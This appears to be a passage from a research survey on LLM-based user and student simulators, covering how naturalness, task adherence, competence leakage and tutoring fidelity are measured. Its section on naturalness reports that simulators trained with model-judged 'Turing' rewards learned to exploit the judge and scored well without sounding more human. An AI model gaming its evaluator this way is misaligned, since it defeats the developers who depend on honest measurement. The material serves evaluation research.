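The researchers warn that such simulators may make assistants look too good, but realsim measures behaviour and does not compare assistants' scores. The conversations come from two older collections. One of them, WildChat, was also the source of UserLM's training data, so part of UserLM's lead comes from being tested on conversations like those it was trained on.

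### Sounding natural and keeping to the task

A simulated user that types "need a letter" and then drifts off task may sound entirely human, but it never tells the assistant what the letter should contain. A simulated user can also do the task but not sound like a person, for example by stating every fact in its first message. Gul, Laban and colleagues measured both problems in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (October 2026), using 2,000 general chatbot tasks with four conversations per task.

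A model checked how much of the required information the user had conveyed. Three programs trained to distinguish human from machine text checked naturalness, and a conversation passed if at least one of them rated it as more likely human than machine. A usable conversation had to pass this test, convey at least 80% of the information, end properly and avoid basic faults such as copying out the instructions.

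| User | Information conveyed | Passed as natural | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0, trained for both | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The criteria also rejected a fifth of the real conversations. The simulators did much worse on tasks that involved more pieces of information. UserLM-2.0 produced usable conversations for 91% of the tasks with one piece but only 13% of those with seven, and a letter can easily need seven. Two of the prompted models also gave information earlier than real users did, with 70% to 77% of it in the first message compared with 56%.

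The study also gives a reason to distrust language models as judges of naturalness. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained a simulator using a model's guesses about which message was real. When Gul and colleagues tried two rewards of this general kind, only 14.0% and 24.5% of the resulting conversations passed as natural, compared with 42.0% when they used no naturalness reward. The simulators had learned to produce messages that the judge model scored highly, even though fewer of their conversations passed as natural. SimulatorArena's simulators weren't trained against GPT-4o, so they couldn't exploit it this way, but GPT-4o may still misjudge what sounds human.

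### Users who are difficult on purpose

A simulator that matches the average user will rarely produce the unusual conversations in which an assistant fails. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces StressSim, which searches for such conversations in booking and customer-service tasks by making the simulated user as difficult as possible without changing what the user wants.

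One model tracks the user's goals, a second plans the next move and a third writes the message. The search changes only the planner's instructions. For each task, it tries several versions, keeps the ones that cause most trouble and has a model revise them, using up to 20 trial conversations. The score for a conversation is

R = −(share of subtasks completed) − 5(1 − C)

C is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 if it isn't. In a valid conversation, the user gives the agent all the information it needs, sounds natural, doesn't contradict or keep repeating itself, and genuinely pursues the goal. A valid conversation scores at least −1 and an invalid one at most −5, so making the task impossible can't improve the score.

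The researchers then ran five valid conversations per task and estimated the chance that four in a row would succeed. By their formula, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, but only 0.2 if four do and 0 otherwise. On the retail tasks, StressSim lowered the average score for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 0.320 to 0.100, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.296 to 0.112. The share of individual conversations in which Gemini succeeded fell less, from 58.8% to 38.4%.

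The most common tactic was to hold back a detail or a later goal until a certain point in the conversation. Another was to refer to something said earlier instead of repeating it. Tactics found by testing smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a fixed set of difficult users may not expose a new model's weaknesses. But simple hand-written users can work well. On the booking tasks, users who wanted an unavailable service lowered Gemini's score to 0.160, while StressSim lowered it only to 0.620.

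Two people checked 100 of the conversations, and their overall verdicts on validity mostly matched the automatic judge's. They agreed with it less on whether the user had given all the necessary information, where the judge tended to be too strict. Valid users may still be rare, and the study doesn't estimate how often real customers behave this way, so developers should report scores for difficult and average users separately.

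The method is harder to apply to tutors and writing assistants. Sharma and colleagues used tasks where a program can check the result, and they warn that a search guided by a model's judgments could exploit that model's mistakes. It would be safer to start with a few hand-written difficult users, such as a writer who asks for "the ending from before" two drafts later, or a student who answers "ok" to every explanation and then gets the next step wrong.

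## Checking whether a simulated student knows and errs like a real one

A simulated student can type "idk is it 2" and still know how to solve the equation. The tutor then has nothing to teach it, and a test of writing style won't detect this problem. Researchers have therefore started to check what simulated students know, which mistakes they make and what it takes to correct them.

### The competence paradox

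A simulated student has to act as though it can't solve problems that its underlying model can solve. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned. Telling it to act like a beginner changes what it writes, but its knowledge still shapes every message. Its mistakes then tend to look like small departures from an expert's solution, whereas many of a real student's mistakes come from a wrong idea that they apply repeatedly.

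Prompting a model to perform at a lower grade level doesn't reliably make it do so. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that, without guidance, strong general-purpose models outperformed the average student in every grade. Prompts that set a grade level changed the models' performance, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all grades. Current models are stronger still, so their performance would have to drop further to match that of the average student.

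Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student. For example, a pupil might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, and so get 351 for 325 − 74. First, the simulated version has to make this mistake whenever a column needs borrowing, so it should get 356 for 512 − 268. Second, its explanations have to follow from the same rule and stay consistent throughout the conversation. Third, on problems that need no borrowing, such as 387 − 152, it should do as well as other pupils at its level, without expert shortcuts or random errors.

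They also propose that every builder publish an "epistemic state specification", which describes what knowledge, strategies and resources the student can use at a given moment, what causes its errors, and how teaching changes both. For the subtraction pupil, it might state that the pupil knows subtraction facts up to 20 but not borrowing, and that after one worked example and one problem done with help, the pupil can borrow from the tens but still not across a zero. The proposal has five levels, which the same pupil illustrates here.

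| Level | What the builder specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing definite | "You are bad at subtraction" |
| E1 | Fixed knowledge or errors | A list of what the pupil can and can't do |
| E2 | Knowledge that changes with an outside signal | The pupil can borrow from lesson 4 onwards |
| E3 | A misconception that causes the errors | The smaller-from-larger rule |
| E4 | Knowledge and learning fitted to real data | A rule and a speed of learning taken from pupils' records |

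SimulatorArena's knowledge profiles would probably count as E1, because they describe the student at the start and never change. They don't specify how much the student has learned by the sixth message, so that is left to the model. E1 may be enough for estimating how hard a question is, but a test of tutors depends on how the student changes.

The specification makes claims about a simulator easier to check, but it doesn't ensure that the model behaves as specified. A builder can put an excellent E3 description in the prompt and still get a simulated student who borrows correctly.

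### Predicting a pupil's next message

In January 2026, Scarlatos and colleagues tested simulated students against the real Eedi pupils, message by message. They removed 60 dialogues with unsolvable questions, many of which had lost their images, and kept 382 of the rest for testing. At each of the pupil's turns, the simulator received the real conversation so far and wrote the next message, which the researchers compared with what the pupil actually wrote. Because every prediction started from the real conversation, a bad one couldn't affect the next, but the simulator also never had to sustain a conversation of its own.

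They used seven metrics for six aspects of a student's behaviour, with two metrics for language.

| Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Dialogue act | Whether both messages answer, say "I don't understand", ask for information, acknowledge the tutor or go off topic |
| Correctness | Whether both answers are right or both wrong |
| Errors | Whether the simulated student makes the same mistake, when the pupil was wrong |
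| Knowledge acquisition | Whether both messages imply a similar change in what the student knows |
| Cosine similarity | How close the messages are in meaning |
| ROUGE-L | How much their wording overlaps |
| Tutor response | How likely the tutor's real reply would be after the simulated message |

GPT-4.1 labelled the pupils' messages, and GPT-5 mini judged the simulated answers. A reply of "idk" to a maths question counted as wrong, so some of the errors are not misconceptions.

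### Measuring a change in knowledge

The knowledge metric needs the most explanation. A separate model estimates how well the pupil has mastered each skill in the problem, having learned to predict whether pupils will answer the tutor's next question correctly. The researchers calculate how much each estimate changes after the real message and after the simulated one. They sort the changes into five equally full bins, numbered from 0 for the largest falls to 4 for the largest rises. With K skills, the score is

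similarity = 1 − Σ|bₖ − b̂ₖ| / (4K)

where bₖ is the bin for skill k after the real message and b̂ₖ is the bin after the simulated one.

In one of the paper's examples, a pupil has to find A in A/10 = 9/15. The pupil has simplified 9/15 to 3/5 and worked out that the top and bottom need doubling, and the tutor asks what the fraction becomes. The pupil types "c", the letter of the correct option, while the simulated student types "6/10". Both are right, but "c" could be a guess. After "c", the changes for the six skills fall into bins 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1. After "6/10", all six are in bin 3. The differences add up to 8, so the score is

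1 − 8 / (4 × 6) = 0.67.

The idea is sensible, but the scores need careful interpretation. A simulator whose messages always landed in the middle bin would score 0.70 on average, so the useful range is narrow. The model behind the estimates is also weak. Given a later right answer and a later wrong one, it would rate the right one as more likely to be right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

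The knowledge score partly measures how easy the tutor's next question will be, as another example shows. A pupil who needs the missing number in 5/8 × ? = 1/6 suggests dividing 5/8 by 1/6, which is the wrong way round. GPT-5 mini, playing the same pupil, writes out the full solution, 4/15, and still scores a perfect 1 for knowledge. Scarlatos and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually leads the tutor to ask something easier, which the pupil is then likely to get right. After a complete solution, the tutor has nothing difficult left to ask.

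### What the simulators got right

The prompted students used GPT-4.1, except for one that used GPT-5 mini with reasoning. The fine-tuned students were Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Some were then trained on pairs of messages to prefer the one that scored better on the metrics.

| Simulated student | Same act | Same correctness | Same error | Knowledge | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L |
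|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50% | 59% | 2.2% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| With personality traits | 53% | 60% | 3.1% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| With a similar dialogue | 51% | 60% | 3.2% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 0.9% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| With a summary of the dialogue | 51% | 68% | 18.7% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned, 3B | 66% | 56% | 8.2% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
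| Fine-tuned, 3B, with preference training | 68% | 57% | 5.8% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned, 8B | 67% | 57% | 6.6% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuned, 8B, with preference training | 68% | 58% | 5.3% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The scores for the tutor's response hardly differed, at 0.19 to 0.20 for every method.

The published error rates are consistent with a total of 908 wrong answers by pupils. If that total is right, the plain prompt reproduced 20 of them, GPT-5 mini 8, and the fine-tuned models between 48 and 74. To see how well prompting could possibly do, Scarlatos and colleagues also tested a prompt that included a summary of the conversation being predicted. Even with that summary, the simulator reproduced only 170 of the errors, less than a fifth.

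Prompting's apparent advantage over fine-tuning on correctness is misleading. Suppose a pupil answers a question correctly 60% of the time, makes error A 20% of the time, and makes errors B and C 10% of the time each. Three simulated students would score as follows.

| Simulated student | Same correctness | Same error, when the pupil is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60% | 0% |
| Has the same chances as the pupil | 52% | 15% |
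| Always makes error A | 40% | 50% |

A simulated student that always answers correctly scores higher on correctness than a perfect copy of the pupil. The prompted students benefited from this because they mostly gave right answers, which were also the most common kind among real pupils. The fine-tuned students' share of right answers was closer to the pupils', though still too high.

The way the models generated text may also have hidden some errors. All except GPT-5 mini always produced the most likely next word instead of sampling. If the right answer is the most likely one, a model that does this gives it every time, even if it has learned exactly how likely the pupil is to get it wrong. In early trials, sampling produced longer and more varied messages but lowered the scores.

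### What people thought of the predictions

Three people with maths teaching experience then judged 190 turns from 38 dialogues. They knew which message the pupil had written, but not which method had produced each of the others.

| Simulated student | Same act | Same correctness | Same error | Similar language (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 61% | 61% | 4.1% | 0.32 |
| With a summary of the dialogue | 65% | 71% | 24.5% | 0.41 |
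| Fine-tuned, 8B, with preference training | 79% | 64% | 6.1% | 0.54 |

This mostly confirms the automatic results. The error rates are consistent with 49 wrong answers, of which the plain prompt reproduced 2, the fine-tuned model only one more, and the other method 12. The judges' labels also agreed well with the automatic ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for dialogue acts, 0.69 for correctness and 0.61 for errors.

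Scarlatos and colleagues did not ask people to check the knowledge or tutor-response metrics, which they considered too subjective. Their study covered one subject on one platform and did not measure emotion. Among the fine-tuned students, the 8B model with preference training averaged 2.3 words per message, compared with 4.1 for real pupils. The fine-tuned models rarely asked for information and sounded much the same whether the real pupil was chatty, terse or helpless. The researchers recommend human checks for any model trained on these metrics.

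### When the simulated student knows too much

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied competence leakage in whole conversations in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* Their transcripts come from a system in which trainee and working teachers practise on simulated children. One of these children is Raphael, the third-grade subtraction pupil described earlier. Another is a first-grader who adds only by drawing circles and counting on from the first number. The third is a fifth-grader who tests every property of a mystery powder because all five seem equally important. Each child's profile lists what the child knows and which misconceptions it must keep, even if the teacher tries to correct them.

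Human annotators found 488 violations of these profiles in 3,339 messages from 130 transcripts. That is about one per seven messages, but the researchers selected only transcripts with at least one violation, so the rate across all sessions must be lower.

Knowledge leakage means that the simulated child uses knowledge or a method it shouldn't have. For example, Raphael is supposed to subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. When a teacher asks how many apples remain if someone takes 30 from 325, he should therefore say 315, but he gives the correct answer, 295. Metacognition leakage means that the child recognises a misconception it shouldn't be aware of, or learns when its profile forbids it. For example, when a teacher offers a hint, Raphael replies that he probably went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time, which a child who needed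 the hint would be unlikely to know.

| | Adding | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 958 | 1,768 | 613 |
| Violations | 181 | 251 | 56 |
| Share with knowledge leakage | 36.5% | 66.9% | 55.4% |
| Share with metacognition leakage | 7.7% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

The researchers conclude that simulated children mostly err by knowing too much. This is clear in the subtraction and mystery powder tasks, but in the adding task the two kinds of leakage account for at most 44% of the violations. The rest include cases where the simulated child couldn't do something its profile said it could. GPT-4o played the first-grader and GPT-5.3-chat played the other two children, so the difference could come from the task or the model.

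Xu and colleagues then took questions that had caused leaks in the subtraction and powder tasks and put them to five model configurations, three times each. They varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. With GPT-5.3-chat, the simulated child broke its profile again in the following shares of attempts.

| What the model received | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
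| The question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, in its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, as separate messages | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the student's part written by the tested model | 70.0% | 33.3% |

A builder who checks a simulated student with single questions could therefore miss many leaks. But the percentages are based on only 20 subtraction questions and 17 powder questions. All came from conversations where GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which makes failure more likely when the same conversation is replayed. Earlier leaks in the replayed messages may also encourage new ones, which would explain why a new conversation led to fewer.

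More capable models generally leaked less, but more reasoning didn't consistently help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions but more in all three versions with a conversation. GPT-5 mini's low error score on the Eedi dialogues is consistent with this. A model that reasons for longer about a pupil's answer may be more likely to work out the right one.

### What teachers noticed

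Teachers can notice faults that no one thought to measure. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored MathDial's simulated students, played by GPT-3.5. Ten found the students attentive, and several found them too wordy and technical for children. Eight said that some of their real pupils give up or go quiet when they can't solve a problem. The simulated students never did this, and one teacher said "there was always a reattempt."

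The simulated students were mostly cheerful or showed no emotion, while real pupils also get frustrated, frightened or embarrassed. The simulated students' knowledge sometimes jumped instead of building up gradually. Some dropped a solution as soon as the teacher questioned it, though real pupils often defend theirs. The simulated students wrote 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12% to 34% for students in human datasets. Some of those datasets record whole classes, so the gap may be smaller in one-to-one tutoring.

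Behaviour that looks like a fault in a simulated student can be realistic. Some simulated students got stuck on the same wrong solution. This frustrated teachers, but most of them recognised it from their own classrooms, and Martynova and colleagues advise builders to keep it. Two thirds of the teachers said that the simulated students sometimes lost track of the conversation, and just as many said that real pupils do the same.

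The teachers' earlier ratings are harder to interpret. During the original project, teachers rated 79% of conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. The simulated student overcame the confusion in 83% of the conversations they rated typical, but in only 43% of the others. Perhaps the failed conversations were odd, since repetition was a common complaint. But teachers may also find a student more believable when their teaching works. In that case, they would rate a student who learns too easily as realistic.

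### What easy recovery does to a tutor's score

If a simulated student corrects itself whatever the tutor says, a poor tutor will look almost as good as an excellent one. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested how much the content of feedback matters. They gave seven models a problem and a wrong answer, told them to play the student who had given it, and then gave them one of three kinds of feedback.

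Suppose the student has answered 63 to 182 − 125 because of the same misconception as Raphael's. Targeted feedback would deal with borrowing. Misaligned feedback would address a different misconception, perhaps about lining up the columns. Generic feedback would say only that the answer is wrong. The researchers calculated

selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where each F is the share of students who switch to the right answer after targeted, misaligned or generic feedback. A score of 1 means that only targeted feedback works, and 0 means that its content makes no difference. The table gives results for four of the models on arithmetic problems with a basic prompt.

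| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The better a model was at solving the problems, the less the feedback mattered. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant barely helped. In another test, the models first had to explain their wrong answer. Several gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, but then abandoned the misconception after any feedback at all.

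The models received the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the test harder. A full profile might help. The study also didn't include real pupils, who sometimes correct a slip after hearing only "try again", so they would probably score below 1 too.

Suppose one tutor always identifies the misconception and another only ever writes "try again". With GPT-OSS 120B as the student, these figures imply that 96% of the first tutor's students would reach the right answer, compared with 93% of the second's. By a standard calculation, a developer would need about 900 conversations with each tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If the rates were 80% and 20%, about a dozen with each would be enough. SimulatorArena's final benchmark had 50 maths problems per tutor, so a test of that size would probably miss the 3-point gap. The better tutor would still score higher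 on average, but if the test also rewarded short conversations, the tutor that writes "try again" could win.

Adak and colleagues list several faults in simulated students, including fake confusion and leaked answers, and note that each one makes the tutor seem better than it is. A simulator with these faults could therefore make a whole group of tutors look ready for the classroom when none of them is.

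Some evidence suggests that tutors' rankings can stay the same even when the simulated student is unrealistic. In *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, Meng and Lin (2026) tested five tutors with simulated students who were engaged, guessing quickly, stuck on one skill, off task or a mixture of these. The tutors' ranking was always the same, and their average scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-4o mini produced those scores by rating the tutors' replies, not by checking whether students reached the answer, so the students' easy recovery would have had little effect on the scores. GPT-4o mini may also have missed differences between replies, since its original ratings of relevance correlated with people's at only 0.33.

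### Whether exact prediction is a fair demand

Matching one pupil's next message is a very strict test. In the invented example above, a perfect copy of the pupil reproduced the actual error only 15% of the time, because the pupil could have made a different one. The fine-tuned models' 5% to 8% may therefore be better than it sounds. Experienced tutors could try to predict the same messages, which would provide a human baseline for the models' results.

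For many purposes, it is fairer to compare simulated and real learners as groups. *EvalConvoLearn* (Moreau-Pernet, 2026), an open-source framework, checks how often simulated learners with given skills reach mastery, and compares their types of error, rate of questions and length of messages with those in real tutoring data. The simulated learners don't have to repeat anyone's exact words. The framework also bases the tutor's replies on messages that real tutors wrote, which should keep the simulated conversations close to the real ones.

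A simulator might do very well on this kind of test even if it gave the right mistakes to the wrong pupils, for example by swapping the misconceptions of two equally large groups. That may not matter when a developer compares tutors across a whole year group, but it matters a great deal when testing a tutor that is supposed to adapt to each pupil's history.

Neither kind of comparison shows directly whether a simulated student responds to good and bad teaching as a pupil would. Real dialogues, like other logs, don't record how the pupil would have replied to a different message. A maths platform could test this by randomly assigning targeted, misaligned or generic feedback to pupils who gave the same wrong answer, and comparing their recovery rates with those of simulated students. This experiment would be more useful for testing tutors than a higher score for predicting messages.

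Closer imitation can make a simulator less useful. Meng and Lin's fine-tuned Qwen model matched real pupils' response times much more closely than a prompted GPT-4o did. But a classifier identified which of the five states each simulated student was meant to show with 76% accuracy for GPT-4o and only 30% for the fine-tuned model, where guessing would give 20%. A developer who wants to know how a tutor treats a stuck pupil might do better with GPT-4o, since its stuck pupils at least behave differently from its engaged ones.

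## Training the simulator on human messages instead of prompting it

A model prompted to act like a user keeps the habits it learned as an assistant. Developers can instead train a model on messages that real users wrote, so that it writes like a user by default. Training takes data and computing time, and the resulting simulator is harder to direct.

### How UserLM learned to write as a user

Most chat models learn from conversations by predicting the assistant's messages. In October 2025, Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to predict the users' messages instead, using conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM then learned to write each user message from the summary and the conversation so far.

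The worker who wanted a thank-you letter after the tornado sent six messages, which would give seven training examples, one for each message and a seventh for ending the conversation. In the first, the model would get only a summary, such as "get help with a thank-you note to a colleague", and would have to write the opening request. UserLM's 343,951 training conversations gave just over a million such examples.

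To test the result, Naous and colleagues measured perplexity on conversations that UserLM had not seen. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ))

where P(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. The figure is therefore roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and lower is better. In the table, every model had the summary of the user's intent.

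| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| USP-8b, an earlier trained simulator | 21.78 | 30.16 |
| UserLM 1B | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| UserLM 8B | 4.33 | 7.42 |

PRISM is the fairer test, because UserLM was trained on WildChat. Even on PRISM, the small version of UserLM predicted people's messages much better than the 8B assistant did.

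The researchers trained UserLM from base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. When they started from the 8B assistant instead, perplexity on PRISM was 27.25 rather than 7.42. Training on a million examples of human messages was apparently not enough to undo the assistant training.

The researchers also compared the words in 2,000 opening messages from each source. On average, 94.6% of the distinct words in a pair of UserLM's messages appeared in only one of the two. The figure was 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o, which tends to phrase its requests in the same few ways. A simulator's score should be close to that of real users, not as high as possible, because random words would score even higher.

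Another test checked whether the simulator stayed in its role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. As the simulated user, GPT-4o held back from answering in only 39% of cases, while UserLM did so in 94%. Holding back suits a user who wants information, but tutors often ask students what they think, and it would be strange for a student never to try to answer. A simulated student therefore needs training on tutoring conversations, where people do answer.

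Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse user simulators. Their evidence is thin, mainly a comparison of two Llama models and another of GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini, but it does show that a stronger assistant isn't automatically a better simulated user.

### Whether a lower score is more accurate

UserLM also made a test harder for GPT-4o, the assistant in every conversation. Naous and colleagues used 65 tasks in which the user wants a maths word problem solved or a Python program written, and each simulator held ten conversations per task.

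| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM as user |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks solved | 74.6% | 57.4% |
| Maths solved | 85% | 46% |
| Coding solved | 70% | 63% |
| Facts revealed in maths | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Facts revealed in coding | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Conversations with added demands | 1.1% | 43.8% |

The researchers describe the lower score as a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people. But about 70% of the drop comes from maths, which made up only about a third of the tasks, judging by the averages. Every fact in these maths problems was needed to solve them, and UserLM left out almost a quarter of the facts. If the user never mentions that a baker gave away six loaves, the assistant can't work out how many are left. It could ask for the missing number, but only if something in the message suggests that a number is missing.

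UserLM also added requirements that were not in the task, such as naming a function "rabbit". Real users do change their minds, but a program that meets a new requirement might fail a check written for the original task.

Some of the difficulty came from the settings. The researchers discarded UserLM messages longer than 25 words, because these tended to reveal the whole problem, and prevented UserLM from ending the conversation. The GPT-4o simulator had neither restriction. Part of UserLM's terseness in this test therefore came from the word limit rather than from training on human messages.

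No real users attempted the 65 tasks, so it isn't clear whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the score with real users. A drop is plausible, since agents in the customer-service studies also did worse with people than with cooperative simulators. But a simulator can also be harder to work with than real people are, which would make the score too low.

### Training an assistant with each simulator

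A simulator can also be judged by how well an assistant performs after training with it. In May 2026, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compared copies of one small assistant, Qwen 2.5 3B, each trained with a different simulator. Each copy trained on about 100,000 simulated conversations. Two other models rated every conversation for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning adjusted the copies towards higher ratings.

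All the simulators used the same 14B Qwen model. Some were only given a role prompt, with or without a real user's opening message and a persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typos. Another was fine-tuned on 268,636 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM was. The assistants were then tested on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users, each with a checklist for marking the reply.

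| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with real opening message and persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with real opening message | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The researchers also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time.

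| Comparison | First assistant preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant with the plain role-play simulator thus made no difference that people could detect. During development it would have looked like a great success, because the model judges' average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when that simulator played the user. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the same assistant scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. A developer can therefore catch some of this overfitting easily by testing the assistant with a simulator that wasn't used to train it.

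The human study doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the role-play simulator in it also had to invent its opening messages. On WildBench, giving that simulator real opening messages closed about a third of the gap, 4.5 of 13 points. Any team with a few hundred real requests can do the same without training a model. WildBench may also favour the fine-tuned simulator, since both are based on WildChat data, but this can't explain the preferences of the 283 people, who came from elsewhere.

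The fine-tuned simulator helped most with open-ended work. The assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items in creative writing than the one trained with plain role-play, and 10.2 points more in editing. The two assistants did not clearly differ in maths and coding, probably because the quality of those replies depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. This result is weak evidence about maths tutors, whose job is to help someone else solve the problem.

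Larger role-playing models did not measurably raise the win rate over the untrained assistant. With personas and real opening messages, it was 61.3% for the original 14B model, 60.0% for a newer 14B model and 63.3% for a newer 32B one, and the differences were within the margin of error. Fine-tuned simulators, however, improved with size, from 67.9% at 7B to 75.0% at 32B. All these models are far weaker than the best of late 2026. But even GPT-5.6 Sol passed as natural in only about a tenth of the conversations Gul and colleagues tested, so a stronger model alone may not solve the problem.

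### Why a prompted simulator worked for COLLABLLM

An earlier study found that people did benefit from an assistant trained with a prompted simulator. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers write a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B without further training, the same model instructed to ask questions, or COLLABLLM, which was trained with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user.

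COLLABLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Among its users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Simply telling the model to ask questions worked less well. People took longer with that version, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over."

A likely reason the two studies disagree is that they used different rewards. The wording of the role prompt can't explain the disagreement, because the 2026 study took its prompt from COLLABLLM. COLLABLLM's reward favoured questions that led to a better final document, and an assistant can learn to ask these even from an unrealistically cooperative user. In the 2026 study, the judges rated helpfulness, and a long, tidy reply can score well on that. Consistent with this, people described the assistant trained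 with role-play as thorough but often stiff and full of bullet points.

The studies also differ in the size of the assistant, the model that played the user and how people gave their opinions, so the reward may not be the only reason their results differ. COLLABLLM was not compared with an assistant that learned from a simulator trained on human messages. Its success shows that a prompted simulator can be good enough to teach an assistant to ask questions, but a trained one might have worked better.

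### Students trained on tutoring records

WildChat contains few conversations in which a student works through a problem with a tutor, so training a simulated student requires other data. Fine-tuning a simulated student on the Eedi dialogues made its messages more like pupils' messages, but it reproduced few of the pupils' errors. Other projects have used longer records or narrower tasks.

In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) used data from Polygence, a company that pairs students with PhD-level tutors for projects lasting several months. Its records cover 100,000 hours of tutoring. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash on the students' side of the transcripts and put a project number in each prompt. When a later prompt reuses a number, the model talks like the student from that project. They compared the results with logs of real students using an earlier GPT-4 tutor.

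| Conversation | Words per student turn | Questions per student turn | Student's share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real student and human tutor | 23.4 | 1.11 | 29.9% |
| Real student and GPT-4 | 25.5 | 0.44 | 10.5% |
| Prompted Gemini and GPT-4 | 66.1 | 1.91 | 22.2% |

With more training, the simulated student's figures moved away from the prompted model's and towards those of real students using GPT-4. The researchers then chose a version partly because it matched the real students' figures, so the match is not independent evidence of realism.

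Each tutor's result comes from 100 conversations, ten with each of ten simulated students. Most commercial models wrote 150 to 300 words per turn, compared with 72 for human tutors, and asked three or four questions at once. They also found out only 40% to 45% of what a human tutor had learned about the student's background. These measures show how far a model is from Polygence's tutors, but they don't measure learning. The 100 conversations also cover less variety than conversations with 100 different students would.

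Before training, another model corrected the grammar in the transcripts and removed interjections such as "yeah" and "gotcha". This cleanup is reasonable for recorded speech, but it removes the kind of untidiness that simulated students already lack.

### How students use feedback

*PARASTUDENT* (Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the student's reaction is easier to observe. In an introductory programming course at Berkeley, students submit code, an automatic grader runs it, and an AI tutor comments if the code fails any test. The simulator receives up to ten of the student's earlier attempts, with or without the tutor's comments, and writes the next attempt. The researchers trained it on 6,911 submissions from 445 students and tested it on 6,316 submissions from 479 others.

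They first compared the share of tests that real and simulated programs passed, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the simulated pass rates would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. On problems that also appeared in training, the distance was about 59 percentage points for GPT-5 with the tutor's comments and 8 for either trained simulator. GPT-5 almost certainly fixed programs that real students left broken.

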